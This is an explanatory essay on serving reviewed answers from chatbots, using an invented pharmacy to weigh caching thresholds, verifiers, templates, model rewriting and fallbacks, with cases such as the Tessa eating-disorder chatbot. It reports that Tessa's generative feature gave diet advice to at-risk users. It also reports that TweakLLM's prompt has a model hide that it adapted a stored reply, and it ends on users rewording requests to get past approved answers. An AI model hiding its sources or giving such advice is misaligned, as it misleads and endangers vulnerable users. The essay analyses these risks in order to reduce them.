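With a 1% error limit, Surplus reached a hit rate of 25.5% on chat and 6.9% on search, compared with 16.4% and 3.5% for vCache. Across 15 combinations of benchmark and error limit, Surplus never exceeded the limit and vCache exceeded it once. Another method set one threshold from the first tenth of the stream and kept it fixed. When questions arrived sorted by topic, its error rate reached 18 times the limit, so a threshold that an owner tunes at launch may not stay safe.

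But a limit on errors across all requests can still allow a high error rate among the requests that the cache answers. On search queries, Surplus's false hits came to 0.66% of requests, within the 1% limit, but it answered only 6.9% of requests, so about one in ten of the stored answers it returned was wrong. For vCache the share was about one in eight. On chat the shares were 2% for Surplus and under 1% for vCache. These figures depend on the benchmarks' labels, and there is conflicting evidence about how accurate those labels are. Cui and colleagues' human reviewers judged search matches more strictly than the labels did, while Xin and Abouelseoud's annotator was more lenient about near-identical questions.

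A pharmacy that advertises "pharmacist-approved answers" should therefore limit the share of hits that are wrong, since that is the risk a customer takes by relying on the label. It should also set different limits for different topics. A single limit of 1% of requests would allow 1,000 false hits in a month with 100,000 requests, and would treat a wrong closing time the same as wrong advice about aspirin. The pharmacy could accept some errors about opening hours but require near-certainty for anything that names a medicine.

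### Checking near misses after the reply

A cautious threshold leaves many good matches just below it. Krites, which Singh and colleagues at Apple published in February 2026, recovers some of them with a verifier, a second model or rule that checks whether a stored answer really fits the new question. The verifier works in the background, so nobody waits for it. Suppose a customer asks "is nurofen ok on top of panadol" and the nearest approved question scores slightly too low:

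1. The customer receives whatever the system would have sent anyway, either an earlier reply from the dynamic tier or a fresh one.
2. The system gives the verifier the new question, the stored question and the approved answer.
3. The verifier checks whether the customer wants the same thing, whether names, places, times and quantities agree, and whether the question needs a current or personal answer. It then approves or rejects the match.
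4. If it approves, the system copies the approved answer into the dynamic tier under the customer's wording. Singh and colleagues call this promotion.
5. The next customer who uses similar wording receives the approved answer.

The customer whose question prompted the check never benefits from it. Promoted answers expire like everything else in the dynamic tier, and the process then has to start again. Promotion also reduces privacy, because it keeps customers' own wording in a shared store.

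In the simulation, promotion raised approved-answer coverage from 8.2% to 19.4% on chat and from 2.2% to 8.6% on search, but left the overall hit rate unchanged. The extra approved answers replaced unreviewed replies from the cache, so promotion improved safety but did not reduce cost. With chat-like traffic, the pharmacy would send approved answers to 19,400 customers a month instead of 8,200.

The static tier in this simulation held only one wording of each question, the shortest that had appeared. Much of the gain therefore came from adding wordings. The pharmacy could get some of that gain without a verifier if its pharmacists approved a dozen wordings of each question along with its answer.

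The coverage figures are also an upper limit, because the simulation had no real verifier. Singh and colleagues approved a match whenever the benchmark had put both questions in the same group, and they considered every request that missed the static tier, however low its score. In a separate check, they gave 100 near misses to Claude Opus 4.5, and its judgments matched those of human reviewers on 99.

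That result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many promotions would be wrong. A sample of 100 is compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 5%, and even a verifier with a high agreement rate can make many wrong promotions. Suppose a verifier examines 1,000 near misses, of which 100 are real matches. If it approves all 100 and also 1% of the other 900, it agrees with a human on 99.1% of the pairs, yet nine of its 109 promotions are wrong, or about one in twelve. Singh and colleagues estimate the added error by multiplying the share of traffic that promotions serve by the verifier's false-approval rate on the pairs it judges. This estimate is too low when most of the pairs are mismatches, as they are here. It would be right if they used the share of approvals that are wrong instead. Each wrong promotion can mislead every later customer who uses similar wording until the entry expires.

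Nobody is waiting for the verifier, so a pharmacist has time to review the matches it approves. The pharmacy could queue these matches and promote each one only after a pharmacist had confirmed it, so that a named person had approved the match as well as the text. Checking whether an existing answer fits a new wording takes a pharmacist seconds, compared with half an hour to write one.

### Checking before the reply goes out

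Singh and colleagues kept the verifier in the background because checking every borderline reply before sending it would slow the system down. Xin and Abouelseoud tested this kind of advance check in a study they revised in November 2026. Xin sells a verification service based on these methods, though the study reports many results unfavourable to them.

Their system sends a stored answer immediately if the similarity is at least 0.97 and counts anything below a lower threshold (0.80 at its loosest) as a miss. A verifier decides the cases in between. They compared hit rates at the same error rate, since any system can get more hits by allowing more errors.

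With a perfect verifier, which read the benchmark's labels, the hit rate rose by up to 20.6 percentage points on chat and 27.9 on search. A real verifier achieved little of this gain. The verifier tested was a cross-encoder, a small model that reads the question and the stored answer together and scores how well they fit. Used as downloaded, it gained 0.9 to 3.1 points on chat. On search, it did worse than a well-chosen fixed threshold in five of six settings and tied in the other. Replacing it with larger models or one with broader training made almost no difference.

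Fine-tuning the cross-encoder, which means training it further on examples from the same traffic, helped much more. It raised the AUC from 0.72 to 0.88 on chat and from 0.60 to 0.71 on search. AUC is the probability that a verifier scores a randomly chosen good match above a randomly chosen bad one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The fine-tuned verifiers beat the fixed threshold in all 18 settings across these two benchmarks and a third set of questions, taken from the website Quora. The largest gains were 6.9 points on chat, 2.3 on search and 0.9 on Quora, far below those of the perfect verifier.

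| Verifier | Chat: change in hit rate at the same error rate | Search: change in hit rate at the same error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Up to +20.6 points | Up to +27.9 points |
| Cross-encoder as downloaded | +0.9 to +3.1 points | −1.7 to 0 points |
| Cross-encoder after fine-tuning | Up to +6.9 points | Up to +2.3 points |

Checking added just 9 to 19 milliseconds to the average request, because each check took about 33 milliseconds and only some requests needed one. That weakens the case for checking only in the background, at least with a small verifier. Singh and colleagues had in mind a large language model as the verifier, which Xin and Abouelseoud didn't time.

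Labelled examples are the harder requirement to meet. On search, fine-tuning with 500 examples or fewer made the verifier worse, and it began to help only at 1,000. It still helped when up to about 30% of the labels were wrong, if the mistakes were random. A pharmacist's mistakes might not be random, for instance if they always overlooked a particular drug interaction.

Fine-tuning can also do harm when traffic changes. Xin and Abouelseoud tried it on old customer-support messages sent to Amazon and Comcast on Twitter. The AUC rose from 0.67 to 0.72 for Amazon but fell from 0.86 to 0.68 for Comcast. Only 1% of the borderline matches were usable in the earlier Comcast messages used for training, compared with 5.2% in the later ones, so the verifier had learned from conditions that no longer held. More training examples generally made it worse. A simple statistical test on the share of usable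 matches detected the change for Comcast and found none for Amazon. This result is suggestive at best, because they ran the test only afterwards and only on these two companies. They also inferred which matches were usable from whether the company had sent nearly the same reply.

They also tested two shortcuts. One rejected a match if the main verbs of the two questions differed, as with "pause" and "cancel". It didn't make the verifier more accurate on the remaining matches, because comparing verbs can't distinguish "convert audio to video" from "convert video to audio". The other tried the second-nearest stored question when the verifier had rejected the nearest. On chat this raised the hit rate by an average of 0.8 points with no significant rise in errors. On search it significantly raised the error rate in 19 of 36 settings, because a weak verifier had another chance to approve a wrong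 match.

### Questions that depend on the conversation

In a conversation, the meaning of a question often depends on earlier messages, which none of the tests so far take into account. AWS's *Multi-turn conversation caching* gives the example of "Tell me more", which means different things after a question about the database Valkey and after one about the programming language Python. At the pharmacy, one customer might type "And if I'm pregnant?" after reading about ibuprofen and paracetamol, and another might type the same words after asking about hay fever tablets. The messages are identical, so their similarity is 1 and no threshold can separate them.

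In *Multi-Turn Semantic Caching for Low-Cost LLM Serving*, Atalar, Beyene and colleagues (2026) studied identical messages sent by two people after different histories. A language model judged the reply from one conversation acceptable in the other only 22% of the time in maths tutoring and 45% of the time in booking cinema tickets. Including the history in the embedding didn't solve the problem. On five sets of conversations, similarity separated acceptable from unacceptable matches with an AUC of only 0.62 to 0.74. In open-ended chat, every cache they tried could safely answer only 1 to 2% of follow-up messages.

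Some systems compare the conversation histories in a separate step. *ContextCache* (2025) describes one that finds candidates using the current question, then compares the full conversations. Atalar and colleagues instead use the judge's verdicts on earlier matches to train a model that estimates the risk that a stored reply is unacceptable. This improved the AUC on all five sets.

They also keep certain facts out of the similarity score. Changing "Paris" to "Lyon" barely changes an embedding but can make a stored reply wrong, so their design lets such details form a key that must match exactly before the system considers a stored reply. This would suit the pharmacy, because if the key held the names of the medicines, a question about ibuprofen and aspirin could never get the answer about ibuprofen and paracetamol, whatever its score. The system would still have to recognise that Nurofen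 is ibuprofen, and to work out from the conversation which medicines "And if I'm pregnant?" refers to.

The complete system is less suitable, because Atalar and colleagues built it to save money. It sends a stored reply when the estimated penalty for a bad match is lower than the cost of generating a new reply. In their main test, the penalty for one unacceptable reply was about the same as the cost of one of the most expensive calls to the model. With 1,000 stored replies, acceptable matches avoided 35% of the generation cost in ticket booking and 41% in tutoring. But the judge rejected a quarter of the stored replies sent in ticket booking and a third of those sent in tutoring, or 8.2% and 13.1% of all requests. A pharmacy would have to set the penalty for a bad match far higher, and would save much less.

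They also assume that a stored reply doesn't change what the user writes next, which they say is accurate when bad matches are rare. A customer who receives the wrong answer may well argue, rephrase or leave, and that answer stays in the conversation history behind anything the customer writes afterwards.

The cautious course for the pharmacy is to match only messages that make sense on their own and treat "And if I'm pregnant?" as a miss. This would lower its coverage, perhaps by a lot. In ShareGPT, a collection of chats that ChatGPT users have shared, 73% of conversations have several turns, according to a figure that Atalar and colleagues cite.

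## Templates and approved answers that a model edits

Even when the system picks the right approved answer, the text may not suit the customer. Someone may write to the invented pharmacy in Polish, count in tablets when the answer is in milligrams, or ask about two things at once. Developers have built several designs that adapt the reply without leaving all of it to a model. In each, software makes a decision after the reviewers have finished, so they haven't checked everything about the reply.

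Suppose that the pharmacists have approved this answer to "Can I take ibuprofen and paracetamol together?":

> Most adults can take ibuprofen and paracetamol together. Do not take ibuprofen if you have ever had a stomach ulcer. Take no more than 400 mg of ibuprofen at a time, and no more than 1,200 mg in 24 hours.

| Design | What happens after a customer asks | What the pharmacists have approved |
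|---|---|---|
| Interpretation only | A model works out what the customer wants, and software sends the text filed under that request | Every word of the reply |
| Template | Software fills the gaps from a database | The wording around the gaps |
| Quotation | Software picks approved sentences and puts them together | Each sentence, but not the combination |
| Editing | A model rewrites an approved answer | The text that the model started from |
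| Example | A model reads an approved answer to a similar question, then writes its own reply | Only the example |

### A model that only interprets the request

In October 2023, Rasa, a company that makes software for building chatbots, announced CALM (Conversational AI with Language Models). A language model interprets what the user writes, and rules that the developers set in advance determine what happens next. According to Rasa's *Put Next-Gen AI Assistants in Production Today with CALM* (2023), users by default receive only replies that people wrote beforehand. The company advertises this as a guarantee of zero hallucination.

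If a pharmacy customer typed "is nurofen ok on top of panadol", the model might return the label "combining medicines" and the names ibuprofen and paracetamol. The software would then send the answer that the pharmacists had filed under that label and those names. The model can also read the earlier conversation, so it could work out which medicines a customer is asking about in "And if I'm pregnant?"

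But the model can misread a message. A customer might write "I took aspirin this morning, not paracetamol. Is ibuprofen ok?" If the model returns ibuprofen and paracetamol, the customer receives the approved answer for that pair, which is yes, instead of the answer for ibuprofen and aspirin. Rasa guarantees the wording of each reply but not that the model will choose the right one. Still, the possible damage is limited, because the model can't invent a dose or leave out a warning, and the software can reject any label that isn't on its list.

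The American bank Wells Fargo uses a model in a similar way. Its assistant, Fargo, handled 245.4 million interactions in 2024, according to VentureBeat's *Wells Fargo's AI assistant just crossed 245 million interactions*. The bank's software removes personal data from the customer's message, and then Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 identifies what the customer wants and details such as the type of account. Chintan Mehta, the bank's chief information officer, said that the model does nothing else and that the bank's own systems do all the calculations. Fargo has since reached 1 billion interactions, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Says Convenience and Personalization Drive Adoption of Virtual Assistant*. These figures measure use, and VentureBeat gives no rate for misread requests. Customers also ask Fargo about their transactions, and the bank can't write those answers in full beforehand, so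 its systems have to supply part of the reply.

### Gaps that a database fills

Customers count tablets rather than milligrams, so the pharmacists might approve a template: "Take no more than [number] tablets of [product] at a time." The software looks up the product's strength and divides the 400 mg limit by it. For 200 mg tablets, the result is two. But if someone has entered a 400 mg product in the database as 200 mg, the software inserts the wrong number into the correctly worded template, and a customer who takes two tablets gets 800 mg, double the limit.

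A safeguard could multiply the number of tablets by their strength and block any total above 400 mg. It would need to take the strength from a second source, such as the manufacturer's product data, because if it used the same wrong strength as the faulty reply, it would let that reply through.

Reviewers can check every possible value for some gaps. If the pharmacy sells 40 ibuprofen products, the template can produce only 40 sentences, and a pharmacist can read them all, plus one more whenever the pharmacy adds a product. A second gap with three age groups would raise the number to 120. Reading the full sentences matters because a valid tablet can be dangerous when combined with a valid age group.

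No such list exists for a collection time or an account balance. For these gaps, the owner can only approve rules for which database supplies the value, what range is plausible, and what the system sends if the value is missing. For ibuprofen, the system could send the original answer in milligrams.

### Approved sentences in a new combination

A system can also build its reply from existing sentences. Verbatim RAG, an open-source program from KR Labs, copies sentences word for word from documents instead of having a model write a reply based on them. Kovács, Schmitt and Recski (2025) entered it in a competition on answering questions using patients' hospital records, as described in *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025*. A language model marked the relevant sentences and drafted an answer template for the question, and the software inserted the sentences into it unchanged.

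The system copied sentences exactly but often chose the wrong ones. Annotators had marked the sentences in each record that were essential to the answer. The system found 57% of these, and only 48% of the sentences it cited were essential. The organisers used a larger model for comparison. Of the sentences that model cited, 72% were essential, but it found only 22% of the essential sentences.

The text around a quotation can also distort it. One sample answer from Kovács and colleagues begins "The emergency salvage repair was performed due to:" and then lists three sentences from the record. The last is about the patient's wound healing well, which can't be a reason for the operation. Kovács and colleagues acknowledge that the framing, which a model writes, may be inaccurate. The competition also limited answers to 75 words, so a model often had to shorten the quotations, and the shortened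 answers were no longer verbatim.

Choosing passages is difficult in other fields too. Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026), in *ACL-Verbatim*, applied the program to more than 100,000 research papers on language technology. They then tested how well various models picked out the relevant words in 100 pairs of questions and passages. A small model they had trained for the task did best overall. The annotators had also selected 65% of the words it picked, and it found 45% of all the words they selected. Mistral Small, with a prompt that encouraged longer selections, found 73% of the annotators' words, but only 34% of what it selected was relevant. It quoted from 65 passages when only 47 were relevant, so at least 18 of the passages it quoted were irrelevant.

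These figures are rough because they come from just 20 questions and the annotators found the task subjective. Recski and colleagues expect the task to be more objective in narrower fields. Short approved answers should also be easier to quote from than research papers.

Correct passages can still mislead when combined. Suppose a customer asks whether they can take ibuprofen and paracetamol together, and how often. The software quotes "Most adults can take ibuprofen and paracetamol together," then adds "Take up to two tablets, up to four times in 24 hours" from the approved answer about 500 mg paracetamol tablets. The customer could easily conclude that eight tablets of each are safe in a day. Eight 200 mg ibuprofen tablets contain 1,600 mg, a third more than the daily limit. The combined answer also omits the ulcer warning.

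Reviewers can't check every combination of sentences in advance. If each of the 500 answers has four sentences, there are nearly 2 million possible pairs. But reviewers can write sentences that are safe to quote alone, for instance by naming the medicine beside every dose, and mark sentences that must stay together. They could also limit the software to quoting whole answers, as the helpline software Ask A Question does with its content cards. KR Labs' *Verbatim-RAG Demo* avoids the framing problem by not calling a large language model when it answers.

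The program's developers concede in *Show HN*, a post on the forum Hacker News, that its replies can be choppy and that it doesn't summarise or combine what different documents say.

### Letting a model rewrite the answer

Awkward wording can be a safety problem if the customer misunderstands the reply or stops reading. A model could translate the ibuprofen answer, use simpler words, or begin with the part the customer asked about. Rasa offers an optional rephraser that makes templated replies sound more natural in context. Rasa's *Unlocking Business Value through Conversational AI with Language Models* claims that this significantly raises the chance of resolving a customer's request. But when the rephraser is on, customers no longer receive only text that people wrote. Rasa's product page lists helping to phrase responses among the model's tasks, so a buyer needs to check whether the rephraser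 is on.

*TweakLLM* (Cheema, Aamir and colleagues, 2025) goes further and changes a stored answer's content to fit a new question. The system is designed to save money, and its stored answers come from a large model, GPT-4o, with no human review. If a new question scores at least 0.7 for similarity to a stored one, a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, receives both questions and the stored answer, and rewrites the answer. Otherwise GPT-4o answers, and the system stores the result. The small model's output costs about a twenty-fifth as much as GPT-4o's. Cheema and colleagues estimate that editing every match above 0.8 would reduce costs to 35% of the original on one collection of real chats and 61% on another.

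They compared the edited replies with fresh GPT-4o replies to the same questions. In a student survey with 175 usable responses, participants preferred the edited reply or had no preference in 274 comparisons, and preferred the fresh one in 213. A panel of three GPT-4o judges, which debated each pair, was less favourable to the edited replies. The table gives the share of edited replies that the panel rated at least as good as the fresh ones.

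| Similarity of the two questions | Questions from Quora | Real chats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 32.9% | 27.5% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 40.1% | 37.7% |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 46.1% | 47.9% |

The panel preferred the fresh reply slightly more than half the time, even for the closest matches. The small model was clearly worse when it answered without a stored reply, so the stored text probably helped it.

Neither test measured whether the edits preserved the meaning of the stored reply, which is what matters most for an approved answer. The small model's instructions don't require it to preserve that meaning. If the new question differs significantly from the stored one, the instructions tell the model that "you need not constrain yourself closely to the cached response". They also require it to hide any sign that it has adapted an earlier reply. A pharmacy would instead want strict limits on what the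 model may change and a visible link to the approved text.

Without such limits, a small edit can reverse the advice. A model asked to simplify the ibuprofen answer might drop "Do not" and write "Take ibuprofen if you have ever had a stomach ulcer." Cheema and colleagues note that embedding models can match texts that share words but have opposite meanings, so comparing the embeddings of the two versions might not reveal the error.

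Translation can change a dose. A Polish version might swap the single-dose and daily limits and allow 1,200 mg of ibuprofen at a time, three times the approved dose, even though both numbers still appear. An untranslated word can also be dangerous. "Once" is Spanish for eleven, so a customer could read the half-translated instruction "once al día" as eleven a day.

Xin and Abouelseoud measured how often rewriting stored answers goes wrong. They had a model, DeepSeek, rewrite answers that their fine-tuned verifier had rejected, so that they fit the new question. DeepSeek then judged each rewrite against a separate reference answer. For each benchmark, they sampled 100 of the verifier's incorrect rejections and 100 of its correct ones.

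| Traffic | Rewrites judged incorrect when the stored answer had suited the question | Rewrites judged incorrect when it had not |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 58% | 61% |
| Search | 24% | 22% |

On Quora the rates were 33% and 30%, but that benchmark contains no real answers, so DeepSeek was rewriting earlier questions.

The error rate for chat is probably too high. Rewriting a suitable answer should be much easier than rewriting an unsuitable one, yet the error rates were about the same. Xin and Abouelseoud read a sample of the rewrites and found that most of the edits were good and that many of the failures came from the judging, for example when one text gave a weight of 0.5 kg and the other a range. The search figures could be too low, because DeepSeek had also written about two-thirds of the reference answers. Xin and Abouelseoud found no sign that rewriting a rejected answer was better than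 generating a fresh reply, but they counted every fresh reply as correct.

One rewrite was clearly a problem. A user asked for pornographic streaming sites, and the reference answer was a refusal. The nearest stored answer was about software for downloading YouTube videos. The rewrite declined to recommend such sites but then offered general video-downloading tools, which came from the stored answer.

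### Approved answers as examples

In the loosest of these designs, the approved answer only guides the model. AWS presents its verified semantic cache as a way to prevent misinformation in fields such as healthcare, finance and law. In the middle of the cache's three routes, used when similarity is between 60% and 80%, the system puts the verified answer into the prompt as an example (few-shot prompting), and the model writes its own reply.

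AWS says in one place that the examples significantly improve accuracy and in another that they might help. The only evidence is the model's reply to the demonstration's question about the newest features of Bedrock Agents. The reply was close to the verified answer but not identical. The verified answer described one feature as a headline announcement at a 2024 conference. The reply described it as one of the "newest and most significant" features and added that it enhanced the product's "flexibility and power". These changes do little harm in a product description, but nobody approved them, and "newest" will become false as AWS releases more features.

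An example can also be relevant but incomplete. AWS imagines a customer asking for the schedule of AWS events in December when the example gives only the verified dates of one conference. The model would have no verified information about other events that month and could wrongly imply that there were none.

A pharmacy customer asks about taking ibuprofen with aspirin. The score is 75%, and the model receives the approved answer about paracetamol as its example. The model might copy the pattern and write "Most adults can take ibuprofen and aspirin together." The example was correct, but it made the wrong reply more likely. The pharmacists' record for that answer includes a warning not to use it for questions about aspirin, so the system should include that warning in the prompt or withhold the example.

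Putting reviewed material in a prompt can help on balance, as it did in the test of HelpMum's maternal health assistant. But the model still writes the whole reply, so the pharmacy shouldn't label the reply "pharmacist-approved".

### Checking an edit

An edited answer is easier to check than a fresh reply, because the system has an approved text to compare it with. If the edit fails the check, the system can send that text unchanged. The pharmacy could combine several checks:

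- Before the edit, software replaces every sentence that contains a dose or a warning with a marker. Afterwards it puts the approved sentences back. The model can change the rest of the answer but can't drop a "not" from a warning. If a marker is missing, the edit fails.
- Where the model has to change those sentences too, as in translation, software compares the numbers, units and medicine names in the two versions. This would catch a dose of 4,000 mg in place of 400 mg, but not two limits that had swapped places.
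- A second model checks that the approved answer supports everything in the edit, which catches additions, and that every warning is still there, which catches omissions.

Xin and Abouelseoud didn't test a second check on their rewrites, so their results don't show how many errors one would catch. The error rate after a check also depends on how often the edits are wrong. Suppose a check blocks 90% of faulty edits and 10% of good ones. If 24% of edits are faulty, the system sends 708 of every 1,000, and 24 of those (about one in 30) are wrong. If only 2% are faulty, it sends 884, and two of those (about one in 440) are wrong. The pharmacy therefore needs a reliable editor as well as a good check.

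The pharmacy can avoid much of this risk by preparing the edits before customers ask. A model can draft a plain-language version and a Polish version of each common answer, and a pharmacist who reads Polish can correct and approve the translation. At ten minutes each, the 100 most common answers would take about 17 hours per language. They would cover up to 46% of questions if the Zipf pattern assumed for the pharmacy holds and Polish-speaking customers ask the same things as everyone else. The system would then only have to choose the right version, and the customer would receive approved text in Polish. For a language that none of its pharmacists can read, the pharmacy could hire a medical translator or send a clearly labelled machine translation with the approved English text underneath.

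## What happens when no approved answer fits, and how users exploit it

Some customers will ask questions the pharmacists haven't covered, however many versions of each answer they prepare. For example, a father might write that his daughter threw up ten minutes after a dose of ibuprofen and ask whether to give her another. The pharmacists have approved an answer about children's doses, but none about vomited doses. His question is a miss, so the fallback determines what he reads next.

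| Fallback | What the father gets | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Generate | A reply that the model writes for him | The advice is wrong, and no pharmacist has read it |
| Refuse | "Sorry, I can't help with that" | He guesses, or asks another chatbot |
| Clarify | "Could you put that another way?" | He rewords the question until it matches the wrong answer, or gives up |
| Menu | A list of topics, including "Doses for children" | He reads the normal dose and takes it as permission to repeat it |
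| Person | A pharmacist | Nobody is on duty until morning |

Pharmacists can approve the wording of refusals, clarifying questions and menus in advance, just as they approve answers. For questions about children's medicines, the refusal could include an instruction not to repeat the dose until the father has spoken to a pharmacist or doctor, and the number of a helpline open at night. A clarifying question works better if it lists the possibilities, for example "Is this about a missed dose, an extra dose or being sick after a dose?"

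Handing every miss to a person is expensive. If the approved answers cover 60% of the pharmacy's 100,000 monthly questions, people would have to answer the other 40,000. At three minutes each, that would take 2,000 hours a month, the work of about 12 people.

Whether to generate or refuse should depend on the topic. If the model is wrong 2% of the time, generating gives 39,200 of 40,000 customers a correct reply and the other 800 a wrong one, while refusing leaves them all without an answer. Generating is clearly better for questions about parking, but for questions about children's doses, the harm from a few wrong replies could outweigh the convenience of many correct ones.

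The harm from refusing is also harder to see. If the father closes the chat and guesses, the pharmacy's records show a short conversation that no pharmacist had to join, and a manager could easily mistake that for a success.

### Bank customers stuck in a loop

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) collected complaints from people in this position. About 98 million people in the US used a bank's chatbot in 2022, according to its report *Chatbots in consumer finance* (2023). Much of the industry relied on simple bots that used menus or keywords to pick a preset reply.

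Customers can get stuck in what the CFPB called "doom loops", often when their problem falls outside what the chatbot can handle. One customer tried to pay a credit card bill on the day it was due, but the virtual assistant "kept sending me in circles". The customer expected a late fee and a mark on their credit record. Another had received a demand for a debt they said they didn't owe. The company's chat kept telling them to log in, but they had no account.

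The bureau was especially worried about disputes, because banks are legally required to handle them and some systems recognise a dispute only if the customer uses particular words. People with limited English are less likely to find those words. A bank could have approved every sentence its chatbot used in these conversations and still have caused the harm, because it gave customers no way to get help beyond the approved answers.

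The complaints don't show how common such loops were, since only people with a problem write to the bureau. The CFPB also said that competition might not remove them, because customers discover how hard it is to reach a person only when something goes wrong, after they have chosen their bank.

More recent evidence suggests that the problem didn't end with the keyword bots. *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a June 2026 poll of 1,001 US adults, in which more than half said they would give an automated system only three minutes before walking away. Respondents most often named a bot that doesn't understand the customer as their top complaint, ahead of long waits on hold. Parloa, which commissioned the poll, sells AI customer service, so it had little reason to exaggerate people's dislike of bots, though it does gain if companies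 think their current bots are bad.

A poor fallback can also discourage customers from using the chatbot again. *Customers are not forgiving of chatbots after a negative experience* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the research firm Gartner surveyed 3,566 customers, and only 27% said they would try a chatbot again after a bad experience. A customer who has been through one fallback loop may never see the 500 approved answers that would have helped with other questions.

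Some governments are now regulating the fallback. US states are passing laws that guarantee access to a person, according to *Every customer should have the right to reach a human* (Elliott, 2026). On 20 October 2026, New York City proposed a rule that would require businesses to disclose automated customer service and let customers talk to a person. Businesses would also have to avoid repeatedly sending people to menus that don't answer their question, according to *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026). The public can comment until December.

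*Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes an anonymous comment from a pharmacy customer who, returning a missed call, had to shout at an AI phone system for more than four minutes to leave a message. The customer was asking only for a voicemail inbox, not a person. If there was a problem with the dosage or the insurance, the only options were to go in person or give up on the prescription.

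The proposal would also require businesses to count interactions with customers who had used the system in the previous 72 hours, according to Brinsa's website, Chatbots Behaving Badly. A customer who comes back the next day probably didn't get what they needed, so the count would reveal some failures that look like successes, though it would miss customers who give up and never return.

### Tessa, a scripted chatbot that began to generate

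In 2018 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, funded a team of researchers to look for ways that technology could help people who never get treatment. The result was Tessa, a chatbot that led users through a course on body image. The team wrote its replies in advance, and it ran on the platform of a company called X2AI, later renamed Cass. "She can't go off the rails, so to speak," said Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who helped lead the team, in KFF Health News' *What Does a Chatbot Know About Eating Disorders?*

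The team already knew that prewritten replies could do harm. In *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (2022), Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues reviewed 52,129 comments from 2,409 users of an early version of Tessa. When the chatbot asked for a small healthy eating goal, one person wrote "Don't eat," and the scripted reply told them to pat themselves on the back. The team replaced this with a reply that thanked the user for thinking about the question, which removed the praise but still ignored what the user had written.

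The early fallback was poor too. If a user asked a question the script didn't cover, Tessa might say it couldn't answer yet, suggest rephrasing, and then repeat its previous message. Some users got stuck in loops and left. The team spent no more than 60 hours over six months reviewing the transcripts. By 10 March 2020 they had made many changes, and they found only minor errors in the 26,305 lines of comments they reviewed from then on.

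*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* disputes that Tessa was ever truly rule-based, because it included an AI algorithm, and cites Tessa's inappropriate replies as evidence. But that algorithm judged whether a user's comment was positive or negative, so that Tessa could choose a suitable scripted reply. Chan and colleagues list the algorithm among the remedies for inappropriate praise. They call Tessa a hybrid, but at this stage its users still received text that people had written.

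In a trial, concern about weight and shape fell more among college students who used Tessa than in a control group. NEDA put Tessa on its website in February 2022 for visitors at risk of an eating disorder.

Later that year Cass upgraded its systems. Its chief executive, Michiel Rauws, said the upgrade included an "enhanced question and answer feature" that used generative AI to write new replies (Michigan Public, *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice*, 2023). The script had handled questions worst, so the new feature probably answered those that Tessa had previously said it couldn't.

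In March 2023 NEDA told its helpline staff that it would close the line and move to Tessa. The overloaded helpline couldn't respond immediately to 46% of first contacts, and some people waited more than a week. Faith Fischetti, a volunteer, asked Tessa common questions from callers and got unrelated links. She told KFF Health News that she worried most that people would leave the site feeling nobody was there for them.

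News of the closure drew many people to the chatbot, Tessa, in late May. Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had once had an eating disorder, asked it how it supported people with eating disorders. It offered tips on healthy eating and, when she asked for more, advice on losing weight and cutting calories. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) recounts that a NEDA official at first accused Maxwell of lying. *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris, 2023) reports that Alexis Conason, a psychologist, then got similar advice from Tessa. NEDA took Tessa offline on 30 May.

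Both organisations apologised, but they disagreed about who had approved what:

| Issue | NEDA or the original researchers | Cass |
|---|---|---|
| The generative feature | NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that nobody told NEDA about it and that NEDA would not have approved it | Rauws said that it was part of the contract |
| A reply in October 2022 that told a user to choose "healthy" snacks over crisps | Fitzsimmons-Craft said that her team didn't write it | Rauws said that it was prewritten and had nothing to do with generative AI |
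| An unsuitable generated answer in early 2023 | Thompson said she didn't know which case Rauws meant | Rauws said that NEDA had reported it and Cass had fixed it |

Both could be right on the first point, because a contract can allow a supplier to upgrade its software without anyone at the client reading what the new software writes. Thompson believed the arrangement left "zero opportunity for generative programming", as she told TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice*. She also quoted Rauws as saying that Cass was still trying to find out how "a closed system" had sent such content. So even the company that had added the feature seems not to have connected it with the diet advice at first.

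If Rauws is right, the snack reply was a stored text that encouraged the kind of thinking about food Tessa was supposed to prevent, so generative AI can't explain every failure in this case. Neither side has identified who wrote or approved the reply. Monika Ostroff, the head of another eating-disorder charity, had reported it to NEDA seven months before the shutdown.

NEDA and Cass also blamed "bad actors" who had tried to trick the chatbot. Traffic had risen by 600%, and Thompson told VentureBeat that off-script replies made up only 0.1% of more than 25,000 messages, or about 25. But the total presumably includes scripted messages, so the share of generated replies that were harmful would have been higher. Maxwell's first question was also something a visitor to the site might ask, not a trick. Thompson told HuffPost's *The National Eating Disorders Association Disabled Its Chatbot* (2023)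 that even 0.1% was unacceptable.

Rauws told The Wall Street Journal (*How a Chatbot Went Rogue*, 2023) that Cass's feature drew only on authoritative sources and that its diet advice came with a recommendation to consult a healthcare provider. Reliable sources were not enough, because standard weight-loss advice can be sound for many adults but dangerous for someone with an eating disorder.

Closed chatbots for this group are still in use. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* reports high satisfaction with a rule-based chatbot in its first six months of real use. The results come from a user survey, which likely left out people who stopped using the chatbot early.

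### Rewording a question until nothing matches

A user can deliberately try to get past an answer bank. One customer might want the model to give a higher ibuprofen limit than the approved one, and another might want it to promise a refund in the company's name. If the chatbot generates a reply when no approved answer fits, the user only has to keep rewording the request until none fits.

Users don't need much skill to get past an approved answer. In AWS's demonstration, ordinary rewording was enough to miss the verified answer, and Intercom's Fin generates a reply for anyone who triggers the same Custom Answer twice in a row.

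For customers who aren't trying to avoid the approved answers, the bank reduces harm roughly in proportion to its coverage:

harm rate = c × a + (1 − c) × g

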